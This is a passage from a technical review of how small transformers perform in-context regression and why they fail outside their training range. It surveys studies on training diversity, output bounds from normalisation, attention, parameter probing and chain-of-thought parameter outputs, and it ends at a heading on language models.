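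The shape of the training distribution also affects when a model's predictions level off, and normal draws leave more room than uniform ones. Uniform draws between −1 and 1 give a typical output of 0.67 and a maximum of 2, three times as large. Normal draws give a typical output of 1.4 but occasionally produce much larger ones, and the predictions of a model trained on them level off near 13.7, about ten times the typical output.

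Garg and colleagues' model passed several tests that used only familiar inputs. In one, the context inputs shared a pattern of signs that the query did not follow, but each individual input was typical of training. In another, all inputs lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, as in Hill and colleagues' experiment, but this model had trained on all 20 directions. Hill and colleagues similarly suggest that the model passed because the shift was between the context and the query, not between training and test. When Garg and colleagues did scale the query alone, the error barely changed up to a factor of 2 and then grew slowly.

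More input dimensions do not prevent the failures, since Hill and colleagues also used 20 dimensions. Naim, Bolte and Asher tried 10-dimensional inputs with functions computed by random neural networks. The transformer's normalised MSE was 0.229 in range, 0.792 when the outputs were ten times as large, and 0.768 when the range of the inputs was tripled. This is weaker evidence than the results for polynomials, because the model was already inaccurate in range. Each network had 1,100 weights and the context had at most 100 examples, so the context did not determine the function.

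Function shift did no harm to Zhang and colleagues' single layer because it uses linear attention, which makes its predictions proportional to the outputs in the context. This proportionality is not guaranteed in deeper linear-attention models, because their attention scores can depend on the outputs, so outputs may be multiplied by other outputs. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained a transformer with linear attention on straight lines, and at the widest coefficient range its MSE was 29.7, compared with 27.1 for the standard model. Liu and colleagues trained a three-layer linear-attention model to compute one step of gradient descent very precisely. When they applied it repeatedly to problems whose parameters were more than four times as large as in training, its estimates diverged.

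### Which procedures remain possible

Each kind of shift rules out different procedures. The table shows how four procedures would behave on three of the tests, assuming the contexts are noise-free and determine the function.

| Procedure | Outputs multiplied by 10 | All inputs multiplied by 3 | Inputs moved from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Many steps of gradient descent from zero, with a step size tuned in training | Accurate | Diverges | Accurate |
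| One step of gradient descent with the training covariance built in | Predictions scale correctly | Wrong | Wrong |
| Least squares, cut off at the largest training output | Wrong beyond the cut-off | Wrong beyond the cut-off | Exact |

The entries for gradient descent follow from its fixed step size. When the inputs are tripled, a step size that worked well in training can be up to nine times too large, so gradient descent overshoots. Moving the inputs from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] only reverses the sign of x, and plain gradient descent starting from zero handles that equally well.

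A step with the training covariance built in, like the one Zhang and colleagues' single layer learns, is more fragile. Suppose it is tuned to straight lines with inputs spread evenly over [0, 1], where it is exact for long contexts. Given many examples of f(x) = x with inputs spread evenly over [−1, 0], it would fit the line 7x − 4, so at a query of −0.5 it would predict −7.5 instead of −0.5.

Across the experiments, standard transformers did badly on all three tests, so none of the four procedures fully describes them. The results in every column rule out least squares, and those in the first and last columns also rule out plain gradient descent from zero. However, a procedure with both built-in input statistics and limited outputs would fail all three tests and could still be a form of regression inside the training range.

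Errors inside the training range also suggest an approximate procedure. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 64 layers on their five-parameter problem and found almost no improvement beyond 32 layers. The MSE stopped falling at about 10⁻⁸, roughly a million times the error of gradient descent run to convergence in the same number format. If each layer performed another exact step of gradient descent, the error would have kept falling. Hill and colleagues found that once the context had enough examples to determine the function, the transformer's in-range error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares.

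Liu and colleagues traced part of this imprecision to multiplication, which every regression algorithm needs. They trained transformers only to multiply pairs of numbers, and an 8-layer model still had an MSE of about 10⁻⁶. They also proved that a single softmax attention layer with one head cannot square numbers exactly for all inputs. A transformer could therefore follow the steps of a regression algorithm but use approximate products that are accurate only for numbers of the sizes common in training. It could also map prompts to predictions without such steps, and we cannot tell which it does from its errors under shift.

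## Why the match ends: training range, bounded outputs and attention

To find out why transformers stop agreeing with regression outside their training range, researchers have changed the training data or the architecture one piece at a time and checked whether the failure went away. Most of these tests come from Naim, Bolte and Asher, who trained small transformers from scratch on straight lines. Their standard model trained on inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. Its MSE was 0.000009 in that range and 27.06 on lines with coefficients between −10 and 10, where always answering zero would give an MSE of about 44.

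### A wider training range

The match may end because training never included large coefficients. To check this, Naim, Bolte and Asher widened the training range of both inputs and coefficients. They tested every model on inputs between −1 and 1.

| Training range | MSE, coefficients up to 1 | MSE, up to 5 | MSE, up to 10 | Mean squared training output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 | 0.44 |
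| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 78 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 1,144 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 | 11 million |

Training on the range from −5 to 5 cut the error at the widest test range from 27.06 to 1.61, but raised the error on the original range about a thousandfold. The model with the widest training range failed every test, even though that range covered all the test lines. On coefficients up to 10, its error was 47 times that of always answering zero.

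Much of this loss of accuracy comes from the size of the training outputs, shown in the last column, which is calculated from the training distributions. Training minimises the squared error in absolute terms, and the squared outputs grow roughly with the fourth power of the range. An MSE of 2,218 is only 0.02% of the mean squared output in the last model's training data. For the two models above it, the errors in the first column are about 0.01% of the corresponding means. The three models are therefore about equally accurate relative to their own training outputs, but the test outputs are much smaller. Naim, Bolte and Asher also do not treat the last model's failure as a limit of the architecture.

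A cut-off at the largest training output cannot explain why the error of the model trained between −5 and 5 rose from 0.03 to 1.61 once the coefficients left the training range. The model's training outputs reached 30 and the test outputs never exceeded 20, so least squares with a cut-off at 30 would make no errors in this test.

### The number of training functions

Every training prompt for these models used a new linear function. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when training reuses a limited pool of functions. They drew pools of up to about a million linear functions with eight parameters from a normal distribution. They trained an 8-layer transformer on noisy examples from each pool and tested it on new functions from the same distribution.

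As before, the weighted average over the training functions has the lowest training loss, while ridge regression is best for new functions. When trained on up to about 64 functions, the transformer performed like the weighted average and predicted new functions poorly. When trained on more, it performed more like ridge regression, and its training loss stayed above that of the weighted average.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training prompts per function. This moved the transformer's predictions towards the weighted average for pools of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 functions, and towards ridge regression for pools of about 33,000 or more. The threshold between these two outcomes roughly doubled each time the number of parameters per function doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. Weight decay, a training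 penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

Turnbull and Simon explain the change using kernel regression, where they can calculate what the predictor learns first. With few training prompts, it predicts with the average of the training functions. With more, it learns a term proportional to the prediction of one step of gradient descent. On average, this term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true parameters from L examples of a function with d parameters, the same factor that Zhang and colleagues derived for one layer of linear attention. At this stage, the predictor works for new functions. With still more training, it learns terms of higher degree, which move its predictions towards those of the training functions.

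On this account, a model that handles new functions has not finished fitting its training functions. The higher-degree terms depend on how the pool differs from a normal distribution, for example in skewness or kurtosis (how heavy the tails are). A large random pool is close to normal, so it contains little for these terms to fit. If this is right, a small pool that is equally close to normal should work as well as a large one.

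Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four functions of three parameters, chosen to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction. A network with fixed random features learned to predict new functions almost perfectly from these four, and had not memorised them after a billion prompts. They also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 functions with eight parameters, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. With a pool drawn from a normal distribution, the transformer first approached ridge regression and later memorised the pool. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% delayed the memorisation. When they removed the excess kurtosis entirely, the transformer predicted new functions well until the end of training.

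Raventós and colleagues argue that unfinished training is not the explanation. With pools above the threshold, their smaller model was still moving towards ridge regression after two million steps, although the trend from smaller pools suggested it would turn back earlier. Those steps amount to about a billion prompts, whereas Turnbull and Simon calculate learning curves for kernel regression up to a trillion. So the experiment does not rule out memorisation later in training.

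Both studies draw the new functions from the same distribution as the pool, so success on them is still output matching. A small pool can explain why a model fails on these new functions, but it cannot explain the failure on steep lines, because the standard model trained on about 32 million different lines.

### New directions and larger sizes

The variety of the training functions matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used linear functions whose ten parameters form a vector of length 1, so each function is a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on functions within a given angle of a fixed direction and tested them on the whole sphere.

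When the training angle was below about 120°, the models were accurate only for functions in or near the training region. Above 120°, they were accurate everywhere, even for parameter vectors pointing almost exactly the opposite way. Changing the number of layers from two to ten did not change the threshold, but it rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy. A wide training angle did not help when the pool of training functions was small.

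Transformers can therefore succeed outside the support of their training functions, where the training loss does not determine the answer. But the region outside that support was small. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and training on half the sphere was not enough. All functions on the sphere also have the same typical output size. The models extended to shorter parameter vectors, but those produce smaller outputs, whereas Naim, Bolte and Asher tested larger outputs.

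Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of which new directions a model can handle. They study a single layer of linear attention trained on parameter vectors from an r-dimensional subspace. With noise-free examples and very long contexts, its prediction approaches

x · Pw

where w is the true parameter vector and P keeps only the part of w in the span of the training functions, meaning everything that sums and multiples of them can produce. If the test functions come from a subspace tilted by an angle θ, the mean squared error is r sin²θ. That is a quarter of the mean squared output at 30° and all of it at 90°.

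If training instead includes two perpendicular subspaces, the error goes to zero at every angle between them, even when no training function mixes the two, because their span contains every mixture. The proof requires long contexts. For r = 5, it needs about 540 examples to guarantee an error below 2% of the mean squared output. In experiments with 20 parameters, a 6-layer GPT-2-style transformer behaved like the linear layer in both cases. After training separately on multiples of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx), the transformer could also predict their sums.

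Kwon and colleagues suggest that many reported successes outside the training distribution involved functions within the span of the training functions. But transformers don't always succeed within that span. Goddard and colleagues trained models on narrow regions of a sphere, and the models failed elsewhere, even though each region spans the whole space. The span of the line x also contains 10x, so a model that handled the whole span would have no trouble with steep lines. Kwon and colleagues used test functions of the same typical size as the training functions, so their results don't show whether models can handle much larger ones.

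One of Naim, Bolte and Asher's training schemes directly tests the rule. They trained a transformer only on constants b and on lines through the origin, ax, which together span all straight lines. Its MSE on lines ax + b with coefficients up to 1 was 0.11, a quarter of the mean squared output. Training on several fixed combinations of the two reduced this to 0.01, which suggests that more directions help. But with coefficients up to 10, both models had errors of about 44, no better than always answering zero.

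For functions with several outputs, spanning the right space is not enough even for a linear layer. Suppose a matrix M turns inputs into outputs, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. With long contexts, a layer of linear attention in the form studied by Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems*, predicts AMBx, where A and B are matrices of trained weights. If every training matrix M is diagonal, the choice

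A = diag(2, 1), B = diag(½, 1)

gives perfect predictions, since the factors 2 and ½ cancel. For a matrix with off-diagonal entries, the same weights double one of these entries and halve the other. Cole and colleagues call a training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if all weights that are optimal for the first, in the limit of long contexts, are also optimal for the second. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for generalisation in their setting. The definition comes close to restating the goal, but it turns the question into one about matrices that a researcher can check, and training on diagonal matrices alone fails it.

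There is also a guarantee for softmax transformers, by Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*. It assumes functions bounded by some R and cuts off the model's predictions at −R and R. The part of their error bound that depends on the shift is

4R √((χ² + 1) · E)

where E is the model's excess error on the training distribution. The term χ² + 1 is the ratio of a function's test probability density to its training density, averaged over the test functions. If a single coefficient ranges over −1 to 1 in training and over −½ to ½ in the test, the ratio is 2. If the test range is −2 to 2 instead, half the test functions have a training density of zero. The ratio is then infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Ma and colleagues thus cover tests in which familiar functions become more or less frequent, but not tests with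 coefficients that training could not produce.

### A bound on every prediction

One suspected cause in the architecture is the normalisation of the final hidden state. Let z be this state at the query's position, with d entries, mean m and standard deviation s. Normalisation first computes uᵢ = (zᵢ − m)/s. By the definition of the standard deviation,

Σ uᵢ² = Σ (zᵢ − m)²/s² = d

so the vector u always has length √d, which is 16 for a hidden state of 256 entries. (In practice it is slightly shorter, because the formula adds a tiny constant to the variance to avoid division by zero.) The model then multiplies each entry by a trained scale factor γᵢ and adds a vector of trained offsets β. The result has length at most max|γᵢ|·√d + |β|. If the decoder takes a weighted sum of the entries with weights v, no prediction can exceed

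B = |v| (max|γᵢ|·√d + |β|)

in absolute value, whatever the prompt contains. Any other continuous decoder also has a bound, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is bounded. This is the bound behind the earlier proof that such models fail ICL2: every non-constant polynomial exceeds it somewhere.

The theorem gives no value for B, which increases with the size of the decoder weights. A model with a bound of one million would satisfy the theorem and could still predict every line in these tests correctly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the bound matters at coefficients of 5 or 10.

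| Change to the standard model | MSE, coefficients up to 1 | MSE, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000009 | 27.06 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 35.98 |
| Scale factors multiplied by 5 after training | 11.2 | 16.3 |
| Trained with scale factors fixed at 2 | 0.000009 | 38.68 |

Naim, Bolte and Asher are cautious about the changes made after training, because the decoder had adapted to the original hidden states. The retrained models, which are more informative, were accurate within the training range but did even worse than the standard model on steep lines. The researchers conclude from the model trained without final normalisation that the bound on outputs is not the only cause of the failure.

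That conclusion is probably right, but this model is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because most of the limit is still in place. In the design that Naim, Bolte and Asher analyse, each layer also normalises the hidden states before computing its update. The updates are therefore bounded, and the final state at the query's position is

encoded query + bounded updates

The outputs in the context affect this position only through the updates. If the query is between −1 and 1, the predictions stay bounded however steep the line is. For a distant query x, the prediction is kx plus a bounded term. Training fixes k, but the correct slope depends on the context. Removing the final normalisation therefore lets predictions grow with the query but not with the coefficients, and the tests in the table changed only the coefficients.

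Another fix keeps large numbers out of the model. Naim, Bolte and Asher divided the outputs in each prompt by their own scale, then multiplied the prediction by that scale, so predictions must grow in proportion to the outputs. The model did better on very steep lines, but its MSE in the original range rose to 0.10. Because squared error grows with the square of the outputs, this implies an MSE of about 10 for coefficients up to 10, even though the predictions scale correctly.

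### Attention on fewer examples

The other suspected cause is that attention narrows to a small part of the context. If the highest attention score exceeds all the others by at least Δ, the position with that score receives a share of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

of the attention over n positions. A context of 40 pairs and a query takes up 81 positions, since each input and each output has its own. A score gap of 2 then guarantees the top position a share of only 8%, but a gap of 5 guarantees 65% and a gap of 10 guarantees 99.6%.

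Naim, Bolte and Asher measured how many positions a head effectively uses by calculating the effective context size, 1/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the share of attention that position j receives. It equals the number of positions, n, when all shares are equal and 1 when a single position receives all the attention. They kept the context in the training range and drew the query from increasingly wide intervals. As the intervals widened, the score gap in the first layer grew, and at a query range of −9 to 9 the effective context size had fallen to about 1.8 positions. That is less than one complete example, while two examples are needed to determine a straight line.

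A simplified attention layer shows how this can happen. Naim, Bolte and Asher remove normalisation and position information, so that the score of a context number t is αxt for a query x, and the query's own score is αx². When x is very large, a head with positive α attends almost entirely to the query itself. A head with negative α attends to the smallest number in the context. The layer's output is then approximately

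x·p + q

where the vector p depends only on the trained weights and the context length, and the examples affect only q. The part that grows with the query is thus the same for 3x + 2 and 5x + 2. If a final normalisation follows, it removes the growth in size and leaves little except the direction of p. This would explain why the predictions for distant queries settled at the same constants whichever function the context came from.

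The measurement is limited evidence about the whole model. It averages over the heads of the first layer, but different heads can attend to different examples. Later layers can also collect information that the first layer missed.

Naim, Bolte and Asher next tried to prevent the narrowing. Dividing all attention scores by 2 in a trained model raised the MSE for coefficients up to 10 from 27.06 to 29.99, although it slightly reduced the error at some intermediate ranges. Dividing them by a million, which makes the shares almost equal, raised the MSE to 40.75 and also worsened predictions within the training range. A model trained with flattened attention from the start had an MSE of 30.41. Models trained with other attention rules had MSEs between 28.06 and 37.50, and a two-layer attention-only model had an MSE of 39.17.

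These tests show that flattening or replacing attention does not repair the failure on steep lines. They are weaker evidence about whether narrow attention causes the failure on distant queries, because the researchers measured the narrowing while moving the query but tested the repairs with larger coefficients and ordinary queries.

Another of their models had no attention or normalisation. One small network processed each example separately, and a second combined the average of the results with the query. The model's MSE was 0.00007 within the training range and 41.92 for coefficients up to 10, almost as bad as always answering zero. This model is not a transformer, so features specific to transformers cannot fully explain the failure on steep lines. One possible common cause is approximate multiplication, which Liu and colleagues found in small transformers, since this model also has to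 learn products from examples with a limited range of values.

### Ridge regression built into the model

The successful repair built the fitting rule into the model. Naim, Bolte and Asher made a hybrid in which a 12-layer transformer receives the inputs but not the outputs. For each input it returns 16 numbers, called features, and the researchers add a constant as the seventeenth. The hybrid then fits the context outputs by exact ridge regression on these features, with λ = 0.001, and applies the fitted parameters to the query's features. Training can change only the features, because the fitting rule is fixed.

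| Coefficients up to | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Hybrid with ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The hybrid's error grows about as fast as the squared outputs, so its normalised error stays near 0.002 throughout. This follows from the design, because ridge regression with a fixed λ makes predictions that scale with the outputs in the context. The model that rescaled each prompt had the same property but was over a hundred times less accurate in the original range. The hybrid also has an accurate fitting rule, although its error there is still about 80 times the standard transformer's.

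The success shows that a transformer can provide usable features for regression on steep lines when the regression step is built into the architecture, but not that training would find that step otherwise. The design also doesn't guarantee accurate outputs outside the training range, since the features for an input of 10 would come from a transformer trained only on inputs between −1 and 1.

Naim, Bolte and Asher point out that in many applications nobody knows the right fitting rule in advance, and the model must infer it from the examples.

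## Inferring the parameters and using them

To predict from parameters, a model must find them from the context and then apply them to the query. The hybrid with built-in ridge regression had exact rules for both steps, so its success on steep lines doesn't show which step a standard transformer gets wrong. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, separated the two steps in small transformers trained from scratch. They found that a model can recover the parameters and still give wrong outputs.

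### A standard model and a compressed model

Mittal and colleagues compared two kinds of model of the same size. The first was a standard eight-layer transformer, whose attention can draw on every context example when it processes the query. This model can predict without computing the parameters, for instance by comparing the query with the context inputs.

The second kind, here called the compressed model, has two parts. A four-layer transformer without access to the query turns the context into one small vector. A second network makes the prediction from only this vector and the query, so it cannot compare the query with individual examples. This second network was another four-layer transformer in one version and a feed-forward network in the other. In the experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, the vector had 256 entries, while a context contained at least 7,500 numbers.

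The researchers suspected that transformers fail outside the training range because they rely on such comparisons instead of inferring the parameters. If so, the compressed model should do better outside that range.

The regression tasks included linear functions of one input, sums of three sine waves with unknown amplitudes, and functions computed by small neural networks. Each context had 16 to 128 examples. There were also classification tasks and three tasks with more complex hidden rules. In one of these, based on the game Alchemy, the model had to predict how potions change stones.

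The regression and classification tests used a query shift. The functions and contexts came from the training distributions, but the queries came from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation. The tests for the other three tasks used new combinations of familiar parts of the rules.

### Correct parameters and wrong outputs

Within the training range, both kinds of model predicted accurately, and the standard model was generally slightly better. With the wider queries, both did much worse on regression, though the standard model's accuracy fell slightly less. Both handled the wider queries fairly well on the other tasks. For classification, a likely reason is that moving a query further from the boundary between two classes does not change its class, so a prediction that levels off can still be right.

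The design of the test alone suggests that the regression failure occurred because the second network misused the parameters, rather than because the vector lacked them. The compressed model computes its vector without the query, and the contexts were like those in training, so the vectors were as accurate as in training.

Mittal and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict the true parameters from the vector, keeping the model itself fixed. The map was accurate in most tasks, although the model had been trained only to predict outputs. A linear map applied directly to the context examples did significantly worse.

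That comparison matters because a nonlinear probe, like those of Akyürek and colleagues, can do part of the calculation itself. Finding a slope requires multiplying inputs by outputs, which a linear map cannot do. If slopes and inputs are independent and symmetric around zero, the best linear estimate of the slope from the raw examples is always zero, so the context transformer must have done the nonlinear part of the calculation.

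Next, the researchers trained the compressed model to predict both the outputs and the true parameters from its vector. This produced only small gains, on one of the rule tasks. Replacing the second network with the true formula did help. For linear regression, a linear map turned the vector into estimated parameters ŵ, and the prediction was ŵ·x. Outside the training range, this model was far more accurate, and it effectively solved most of the tasks.

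The formula keeps the error from growing faster than the outputs, though it does not make the estimate of w more accurate. The prediction error is (ŵ − w)·x, so tripling the spread of the queries multiplies both the MSE and the mean squared output by 9, leaving the normalised error unchanged.

Functions computed by neural networks were the exception. The model did poorly on them with the true formula, and Mittal and colleagues suspect that the parameters were too hard to infer. Those networks had two inputs and 64 hidden units, so they had at least 192 weights, more than the number of examples in any context. Different weights can also define the same function, so the context cannot uniquely determine the weights.

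In further tests on linear functions, the researchers varied the number of inputs, the context length and the model size. Outside the training range, the standard model reliably did better than the compressed model, except when the compressed model used the true formula.

These results contradict the claim that recovering the parameters is enough for accuracy outside the training range. Mittal and colleagues suggest that recovering them may still be necessary. It isn't necessary for straight lines, at least in principle, because the weighted sum of two outputs described earlier gives the correct value everywhere without computing a slope.

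### Why the second step fails

Even with the exact slope a, the second network still has to multiply it by the query x. One way to multiply uses squares:

ax = ((a + x)² − (a − x)²)/4

Suppose a network has learned to square numbers between −4 and 4 but extrapolates linearly outside that range, returning 8|s| − 16 instead of s². The table shows its predictions for a = 2.

| Query | Right answer | Prediction |
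|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.75 |
| 9 | 18 | 8 |
| 100 | 200 | 8 |

The predictions level off at 4a, although the network has the correct slope throughout. Mittal and colleagues did not examine how their networks multiplied, so this example only illustrates how the second step can fail.

For the feed-forward version, a more general argument shows that the second step must fail somewhere. Its hidden units compute max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of inputs plus a fixed offset. Dividing all the network's inputs and offsets by a positive number t therefore divides its output by t. Let g(z, x) be the prediction for the context vector z and the query x. Then g(z, tx)/t is the output of the same network for the inputs z/t and x, with every offset divided by t. As t grows, z/t and the offsets go to zero, so g(z, tx)/t approaches a limit that depends on x but not on z.

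Very far from the training range, the network's output therefore has the same slope for every context, so it cannot match both 3x and 5x there, however accurately z records the slope. We cannot tell from this argument how far away this happens, so we cannot use it to predict the error at three times the training spread.

### Prediction and parameter readout can rank models differently

Even within the training range, the vector that gives the best predictions may not be the one from which the parameters are easiest to recover. Gondal, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Function Contrastive Learning of Transferable Meta-Representations*, using sine waves with unknown amplitude and phase. They compared three non-transformer models that each average encoded examples into one vector.

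Two of the models, the conditional neural process and the neural process, learn their vectors by predicting outputs. The neural process also represents its uncertainty about the function. Gondal and colleagues proposed the third, which learns only to recognise whether two sets of examples come from the same function. After training it, they froze its vectors and trained a separate network to predict outputs from them. For all three models, they trained a linear map to predict the function's parameters from the vectors. The table shows the MSE with 20 examples.

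| Model | Outputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neural process | 0.218 | 0.0037 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.149 | 0.0049 |
| Trained to recognise functions | 0.100 | 0.0032 |

The conditional neural process predicted outputs more accurately than the neural process but recovered the parameters less accurately. The evidence that the ranking reverses is weak, because the difference in parameter error is about as large as the variation between training runs. The third model did best on both, so training a model to identify the function can also improve its predictions within the training range.

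### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

A probe can find a quantity in a model's hidden states but cannot show that the predictions depend on it. For instance, we could make the weighted-sum program also compute the slope and store it. A probe would find the slope perfectly, but changing the stored value would not change any prediction.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed in controlled tests on language tasks that probes extracted properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require them. A probe can also learn much of the answer on its own. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a common check for this, in which researchers give every word a random label and train the probe to predict it. In one example, a probe was 97.5% accurate on the real language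 task and 91.9% on the random labels.

In an intervention, researchers change a model's hidden state and observe the effect on its prediction. If the model predicts 3x + 2 from a stored slope and intercept, changing the stored slope from 3 to 5 should change its prediction at x = 10 from 32 to 52. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) counts a vector from one context as a "function vector" only if inserting it into another context makes the model answer new queries according to the first context's function.

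In the compressed model, replacing the whole vector must have this effect, because the second network has no other information about the context. Mittal and colleagues therefore tried a more demanding edit, in which they changed one part of the rules and left the rest alone. They used Alchemy, where three separate parts determine how potions change stones:

1. They ran the model on two contexts whose rules differed in only one part.
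2. They copied a 10-dimensional component of the vector from the second run into the first.
3. They checked whether the model now gave the right answer for the first set of rules with that one part changed.

A search procedure chose the component that worked best on some pairs of contexts, and the researchers tested it on other pairs. Changing a rule sometimes leaves the answer the same, so they corrected the score for the accuracy without any edit. If that accuracy were 60% and the edit raised it to 90%, the score would be (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75.

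The edits changed the compressed model's predictions as expected. The same kind of search failed in the standard model, but this does not show that the model lacks such a component, because the information may be spread over many layers and positions. The experiment also provides little evidence about regression, where the linear map shows that the vector contains the parameters, but no comparable edit shows that the second network uses them to predict.

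### Models trained to write out the parameters

If a model outputs the parameters, someone else can apply them to the query exactly. Accuracy outside the training range then depends only on whether the model still finds the right parameters. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies this task for linear functions, using one layer of linear attention. The model outputs its estimate of the weights w as a list of numbers, unlike a language model that states a rule in words.

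The model starts from an estimate of zero and repeatedly adds a new estimate to the prompt. It was trained to predict successive steps of gradient descent, followed by the true parameters.

Without these written steps, such a layer can do no better than the single step described earlier, which has a normalised error of 0.35 for the 10 parameters and 20 examples in Huang and colleagues' experiments. With ten written steps, the error was near zero, and it fell further as the number of steps increased to 40. They also prove that training from suitable starting weights leads to this procedure.

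The proof covers some shifts in the input distribution. In a direction where the inputs have variance λ, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − ηλ when the context is long, so the error shrinks only if ηλ lies between 0 and 2. The theorem guarantees accurate parameters when every eigenvalue of the input covariance lies between δ/η and (2 − δ)/η, for some fixed δ above zero. The guarantee also requires enough examples and steps, and parameters drawn from the same distribution as in training.

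The table applies this to the step size in their experiments, η = 0.4, with training inputs of variance 1.

| Inputs multiplied by | Error multiplied by, per step | Share of the initial error after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.96 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | −2.6 | About 1.4 million % |

Doubling the inputs is harmless here, although it made a single trained step four times too large. Each step compares the current estimate with the examples, so the later steps correct the first. The model needs more steps when the inputs are smaller, but tripling the inputs makes the error grow with each additional step.

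The theorem does not cover larger parameters, but the trained layer handles them too, because when gradient descent starts from zero, its estimates scale with the outputs. This advantage comes from linear attention. Training a model to output parameters does not guarantee it, as the softmax transformer of Liu and colleagues showed.

Huang and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited training data. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) analyse a similar layer trained on M functions with D parameters each and K steps of gradient descent per function. When D is large and each context has more examples than parameters, the layer learns the exact procedure if M(K − 1) exceeds D. With 100 parameters, meeting this condition takes more than 100 training functions at two steps each, or more than 10 at 11 steps each. Contexts with fewer examples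 than parameters require more training.

Below this threshold, with long enough contexts, the layer corrects its estimate only in the directions it has learned. In any other direction, it adds roughly the same amount at every step. With a step size of 0.15 and a very long context, the estimate in those other directions is about right after 7 steps but three times the correct value after 20. In other cases, repeated steps amplify earlier errors exponentially. A model can therefore produce accurate parameters after a few steps without having learned a procedure that converges to them.

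Further training can also change the procedure. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, Cai and Cao (2026) first trained a similar model to follow gradient descent, then trained it to match the true parameters at every written step. The model came to follow the Heavy-Ball method, which is faster than gradient descent because each step also adds a fraction of the previous one. Their theorem covers only inputs like those in training, so the range proved for gradient descent does not automatically apply to the new procedure.

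Researchers also train models to output parameters for other kinds of functions. The models in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) output a probability distribution over the parameters, which also shows how uncertain their values are. *In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) evaluates such distributions and single estimates by the predictions they give. In both papers, a person supplies the formula that turns parameters into outputs, as Mittal and colleagues did when they replaced the second network.

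### Separate representations joined by a fixed product

The correct formula is often unknown. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built only its general form into their architecture, CoQE. A transformer turns the context into a task vector ω, and a small network turns the query into a feature vector φ(x). The prediction is the inner product ω·φ(x), the sum of the products of matching entries.

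A single layer of linear attention makes predictions of this form, but Chen and colleagues prove that softmax attention in general does not, no matter which fixed, finite set of features is used.

Chen and colleagues repeated Mittal and colleagues' test on linear functions with 10 parameters, using queries three times as spread out. CoQE had a lower error than a standard transformer. Chen and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier result, but the two findings are compatible, because Mittal and colleagues' compressed model also improved once its second step was a fixed product, and CoQE has such a product from the start.

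CoQE also had lower errors in three other tests, but the tests were mild. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the inputs or the parameters, they used factors of only 0.8 and 1.2.

This success is not evidence that CoQE recovers the true parameters. Doubling every feature and halving every entry of ω leaves the predictions unchanged, as does any invertible linear change of the features with a matching change of ω. In one experiment, every function was a weighted sum of five fixed terms, such as x₂² and cos(πx₄). The five learned features roughly resembled these terms, but training did not determine their scale or exact shape.

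The architecture also cannot predict correctly for every query, because the network that computes φ(x) normalises its hidden layer. For any given context, this keeps the predictions between two limits, as in a standard transformer, even if ω is exactly right for queries like those in training.

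## Language models that can state the function

Chen and colleagues had to decide in advance how CoQE would apply its parameters to a query. A large language model can write the formula itself, in words or in code, or it can skip the formula and predict the next output. These routes differ in where the parameters come from and what applies them:

| Route | What finds the parameters | What applies them to the query |
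|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output directly | Unknown, and perhaps nothing does | Unknown |
| Stating the rule, then following it | The language model | The language model |
| Writing a complete program | The language model | A computer |
| Writing code that fits the examples | A fitting routine, within a class the model chose | A computer |

When a model's direct predictions are accurate on familiar kinds of input, this is evidence only that it matches the function's outputs. Stating the formula correctly counts as parameter recovery in the 2024 sense, but it does not show that the model uses that formula in its direct predictions.

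The findings on small regression transformers may not apply to language models. The final normalisation bounds the small models' predictions. A language model writes a number as a series of tokens, short pieces of text such as a few digits, so normalisation limits the score of each token but not the size of the number. A language model's training range is also unknown.

### Predicting from numerical examples

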